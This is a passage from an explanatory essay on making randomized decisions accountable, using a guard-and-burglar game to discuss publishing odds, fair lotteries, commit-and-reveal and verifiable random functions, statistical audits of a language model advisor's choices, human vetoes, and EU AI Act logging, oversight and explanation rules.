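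For example, suppose the burglar needs to expect more than 0.6 in goods to justify the effort and risk of a break-in, and he believes each site holds goods worth 1. He expects the guard to split her nights evenly, which would give him an average of 0.5, so he stays at home. If she publishes the true values of 3 and 1, he can expect 0.75, so he comes. A burglar who already knew what B held could work out the value of A from just the odds of her guarding each site.

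Publishing odds can also backfire if opponents can change which odds apply to them. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) notes that tax offices and airport security may have to keep part of their rules secret so that people can't game them. Suppose a tax office audits 30 percent of returns with large cash expenses and 5 percent of the rest. A cheat who learns this can move a false claim to another line of the form and cut his risk of an audit from 30 percent to 5 percent. The odds are safe to publish only if the office chose them expecting cheats to do this.

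A principal can instead publish the odds and show the payoffs only to an auditor. Publishing the software's source code would add little for most readers. Kroll and colleagues point out that even experts often struggle to predict a program's behavior from its code, and that a machine learning system's code does not contain the rule the system learned from its data.

### Giving reasons for a single decision

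The random number that night was 0.80, and the guard goes to A only when the number is below 0.75. This explains why she went to B, but not why B was an acceptable choice or why it had a 25 percent chance. To explain those, she has to describe how the odds make the two sites equally attractive to the burglar. She could have given this explanation before the draw, and it is the same every night.

The owner of site A may find this explanation unconvincing after a burglary, because the guard lost 3 that night and would have lost nothing by standing at A. The random mix is still her best protection against a burglar who learns her habits, so the owner should judge the odds she chose rather than one night's result. But people usually ask for an explanation after a bad result, when this one is hardest to accept.

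The owner of site B may have a better complaint. In equilibrium, the burglar tries A one night in four and B on the other three. The expected losses at the two sites are

$$\text{A: }\tfrac14\times\tfrac14\times3\approx0.19,\qquad \text{B: }\tfrac34\times\tfrac34\times1\approx0.56.$$

The owner of B bears three-quarters of the total loss, although his goods are worth a third as much as the other owner's. If both owners pay the guard the same fee, he can reasonably ask why she spends so few nights at his site. Dividing her nights evenly would double the total loss against a burglar who knew her odds, so sharing the losses might be better. Telling him how the draw came out would not answer his complaint, which is about the odds.

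People affected by official decisions may deserve more than an account of the random draw. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A driver picked at random for a search cannot contest the result of a fair draw, but she can challenge her odds of being picked or the choice of drivers included in the draw.

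A fair draw can also be part of an unfair policy. If police search randomly chosen cars in only one neighborhood, the draw treats every car there equally, but the policy may still discriminate. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) similarly argues that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than code, so techniques such as randomization can't guarantee that a system is free of it.

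### When fairness calls for a lottery

Sometimes a random choice is fairer than one based on reasons. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, using the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim. A person has a claim to something when fairness requires others to give it to her. Two patients who need the same kidney and are alike in every relevant way have equal claims to it. A rule that always picks one of them overrides the other's claim, while a lottery gives each a chance at the kidney, which Broome considers the next best thing to getting it.

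If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, which improves that person's chances without reducing the other's to zero. One version gives person $i$, whose claim has strength $c_i$, the probability

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Two patients with claims of 0.9 and 0.8 would have chances of 53 and 47 percent. A rule that always picked the highest score would give them chances of 100 and 0 percent.

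The scores are only estimates, which strengthens the case for randomizing. In a data set that researchers often use to practise predicting income, 95 percent of people have recorded characteristics that appear among both high and low earners. A small difference between two people's scores may therefore mean very little.

Lotteries can also prevent the same person from losing everywhere. Jain, Creel and Wilson cite a report that more than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the same hiring vendor, HireVue. If ten employers use the same ranking and it puts an applicant just below the cutoff, all ten will reject her. If each employer held its own lottery and gave her a 20 percent chance, the chance that all ten would reject her would be about 11 percent. An arbitrary rejection by one employer may do her little harm if others choose differently, but it is much more serious when a whole industry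 repeats it.

This supports random choice only where several people have claims to something that cannot go to all of them. It doesn't justify every strategic mix, because the guard sets her odds by what the burglar stands to gain rather than by people's claims, as in a fair lottery. If the owners of A and B have equal claims to protection, fairness may call for even odds, but the burglar would exploit those odds.

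### Proving that a draw was genuine

A random process can easily lose accountability, as Kroll and colleagues explain, because any result it could have produced appears to follow the rules. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, nobody can show that one particular tails was improper. An operator can also rerun a program until it gives the result he wants. Suppose the guard is corrupt and wants to leave site A uncovered on five particular nights so that a friend can rob it. About one random schedule in 1,024 would do this, so she could get one almost instantly by rerunning her program, and an inspector who read the program would find nothing wrong with it.

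According to an article on the LSE's blog site, publishing the code of a computerised lottery does not solve this problem, because the software often takes its randomness from things like the time of day or network activity, which a reviewer can't recreate. Kroll and colleagues recommend the solution Foster used, in which the software calculates its random numbers from a stored seed so that an auditor can replay the draw.

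However, an operator who can choose the seed can still try many seeds and keep a favorable one. The seed should therefore come at least partly from outside, for example from dice rolled in public or a trusted organisation that publishes random numbers. These sources can fail too. The 1969 US draft lottery, which chose men by birthday, favored some months over others. Later, a lottery employee installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

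### A commit-and-reveal exchange

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. Someone with a secret value combines it with a random opening key to calculate a short code, then publishes the code. Other people can't work out the value from the code, and its owner can't later find a different value and key that match. The guard could use a commitment as follows:

1. At noon, her software picks a secret random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and sends the site owners a commitment to it.
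2. The owners then roll two ten-sided dice in public and get 18.
3. The software adds the numbers and keeps the last two digits, which gives 80. Under the rule that the guard filed in advance, 0 to 74 means A and 75 to 99 means B, so she goes to B.
4. The next morning, she reveals the number 62 and the opening key. The owners check them against the commitment, repeat the addition and compare the result with her patrol record.

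The burglar can see the commitment and the dice, but every secret number from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so for him the chance of A is still 75 percent. The guard can't pick a number to get the site she wants, because she commits before she sees the dice. The owners can't control the result either, because they roll without knowing her number. The opening key is necessary because there are only 100 possible numbers, and without it the burglar could calculate the code for each one and see which matched.

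The exchange proves what the software chose, but not where the guard stood, so the patrol record has to come from something she can't alter, such as a sensor at each site. She could also ignore a draw and then refuse to open the commitment. According to Kroll and colleagues, this shows that someone has misbehaved, but observers can't tell how. The owners could treat a refusal like a missed patrol.

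The guard also needs a new secret number every night. If one number produced a month of draws, revealing it after the first night would let the burglar work out the rest of the schedule.

Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a similar scheme for airport searches. In the morning, officials commit to a secret number and then roll dice in public. The sum of the secret number and the roll is the key for the day, and a fixed function combines it with each traveller's name to decide whether to search that person. Officials reveal the secret number at the end of the day so travellers can check their own results. Using names also prevents officials from reordering decisions to give particular people the results they want, a trick that Kroll and colleagues warn about.

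### Verifiable random functions

The guard can avoid making a new commitment each night by using a verifiable random function, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999. She creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public key. Each night, her software combines the secret key with the date to produce a random-looking number and a proof. She publishes the number and the proof the next morning, and anyone with the public key can confirm that no other number would have been valid for that date.

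Nobody can predict the numbers without the secret key, but a burglar who stole it could work out every future draw. The guard could also cheat by creating thousands of keys and publishing the one whose schedule she liked best. Once she has published her key, the owners could prevent this by rolling dice each day and having the software combine the result with the date.

### Repeating the model's part

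These methods verify the draw, but if a language model helped to set the odds, an auditor may also want to repeat the model's work. Two runs can give different answers even with the same model, prompt, temperature and seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In the arithmetic most computers use, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ comes out slightly larger than $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and so all the text after it. Software that always adds in the same order can avoid this, but it is usually slower.

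The guard can avoid most of the problem by using the model only to estimate the payoffs. She saves its answer and commits to it before the draw. An auditor can then recalculate the odds and repeat the draw with ordinary software, rerunning the model only to check that the saved answer is genuine.

If the payoffs have to stay secret even from the auditor, the guard could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues describe a system that commits separately to the decision rule, the inputs and the result, then proves that applying the rule to those inputs gives that result. In principle this could cover a language model's calculations, but producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The proof also shows only that the guard followed the rule, not that the rule was good.

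### Checking the odds by counting

When a model makes the random choice internally, as in the string method described earlier, an auditor may have no separate draw to verify. The auditor can still count the results, but needs many of them. Suppose the guard promises to cover A 75 percent of the time but covers it 90 percent of the time. The auditor accuses her if she covers B fewer times than a threshold, which is set so that an honest guard has at most a 5 percent chance of being accused.

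| Nights observed | Accuse her if she covered B on | False accusation if she is honest | Chance of catching her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no possible count | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 1 night or fewer | 2.4% | 39% |
| 30 | 3 nights or fewer | 3.7% | 65% |
| 50 | 7 nights or fewer | 4.5% | 88% |
| 100 | 17 nights or fewer | 3.8% | 99% |

After ten nights, even a guard who has never covered B is not suspicious enough, because an honest guard would do the same 5.6 percent of the time. The 50-night figures come from the binomial distribution. If she covers B with probability $b$ each night, the chance of an accusation is

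$$\sum_{j=0}^{7}\binom{50}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{50-j},$$

which is 4.5 percent for $b=0.25$ and 88 percent for $b=0.10$.

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. The auditor needs about 440 nights to have an 80 percent chance of telling a promised rate of 75 percent from an actual rate of 80 percent. The restaurant inspector's case is even harder, because her policy works at 51 percent but fails at 49. Telling these apart with the same reliability would take about 3,900 weekly decisions, or 74 years, so she would do better to let people verify each draw.

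The choices must be independent of each other as well as having the right frequency. If the guard repeatedly covers A for three nights and then B for one, she covers B 12 times in 50 nights and passes the counting test, but a burglar who has noticed the pattern always knows where she will be. The auditor could catch her by counting how often she changes sites, which is 24 times. Independent draws with 12 nights at B would average about 18 changes and reach 24 only 1.5 percent of the time.

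A test for one pattern can miss others. Foster tested whether each of three open-weight models, answering without reasoning, chose an action with the same probability across 12 versions of the same prompt. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, role and prizes, the probability differed between versions. An auditor who pooled all the versions would have missed these differences.

The auditor should therefore group the record by anything the burglar might know, such as the day of the week or the order in which the prompt lists the sites. Each group needs enough observations of its own, so checking whether the guard keeps to her odds on Mondays would take about 50 Mondays, or nearly a year.

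### When people overrule the draw

A supervisor who can cancel draws becomes part of the guard's strategy. If he cancels some of the draws for one site and sends her to the other, the burglar can learn the new odds and respond to them:

| What the supervisor cancels | How often she covers A | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 0.75 |
| One in five draws for B | 80% | 0.80 |
| Every draw for B | 100% | 1.00 |
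| One in five draws for A | 60% | 1.20 |

Some vetoes are justified. The supervisor may know that the alarm at A failed this afternoon, which the software did not account for. It is usually better to add this fact before the draw and recalculate the odds, as the airport police could set constraints before ARMOR drew up a schedule. People still need to be able to stop a dangerous action after the draw. Any such veto should be recorded with a reason, and the auditor should count where the guard went, not where the software sent her.

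The supervisor's decisions may also depend on what the advisor shows him. If it shows odds of 75 to 25, he can check whether both options are sensible. But he may read 75 percent as the advisor's confidence that A is right and send the guard there every night. The models Foster tested made a similar mistake by always picking the option with the higher stated probability. If the supervisor understands the odds but chooses the site himself each night, he may switch too often, as the tennis players did.

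An advisor that shows only "go to B" avoids this, but the supervisor can't tell whether B was a deliberate random choice or a mistake. In the convoy example, an order to take either the southern road or the marsh track might surprise him, but the marsh track should never be an option. If he gets used to accepting surprising advice, he may accept the marsh track too.

A better design might show the supervisor the options and their odds, make the draw once the supervisor approves them, and then show the chosen action. The supervisor would judge the plan before seeing a result they might dislike. No published experiment seems to compare these designs for language model advisors, so it is unclear how much the difference matters in practice.

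### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for two groups of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The first group is systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit (Annex III). The second is systems that are regulated products or safety components of them (Annex I). The Act applies to providers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Much strategic advice, such as where a warehouse guard should stand, probably falls outside both groups, but the requirements show what the law may expect of random advice in more sensitive fields.

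**Logging.** The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they worked. Organisations that use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The article doesn't mention seeds or commitments, but an auditor tracing a random decision would need the odds, the rule and the random number as well as the result, such as "B". Any seeds in the log should be ones that the software has already used.

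Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, developers should design high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can understand how they work. For a random advisor, this would presumably include explaining that the same question can lead to different recommendations, and why.

**Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a system's overseers be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. They must also be able to stop the system, or to disregard or override its output "in any particular situation". A rule that banned every veto after the draw could therefore break the law. But overseers need only have the power to override, so a principal can keep vetoes rare and record each one.

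Ordinary logs may miss those vetoes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough, because many serious failures come from the way people delegate to AI systems and oversee them. If a log recorded each draw but left out the vetoes, the recorded draws could match the intended odds even if the guard went to A every night.

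**Explanation.** Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives the text of the article, which applies to decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the exception for safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. The main elements of a random decision would plausibly include the options, the odds and the reasons for them, so an organisation that disclosed only the draw would be taking a legal risk.

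The requirements for logging, transparency and oversight do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The start was delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

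Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that used AI to choose its convoy routes would therefore have to set its own rules for recording the random draws and deciding who could overrule them.
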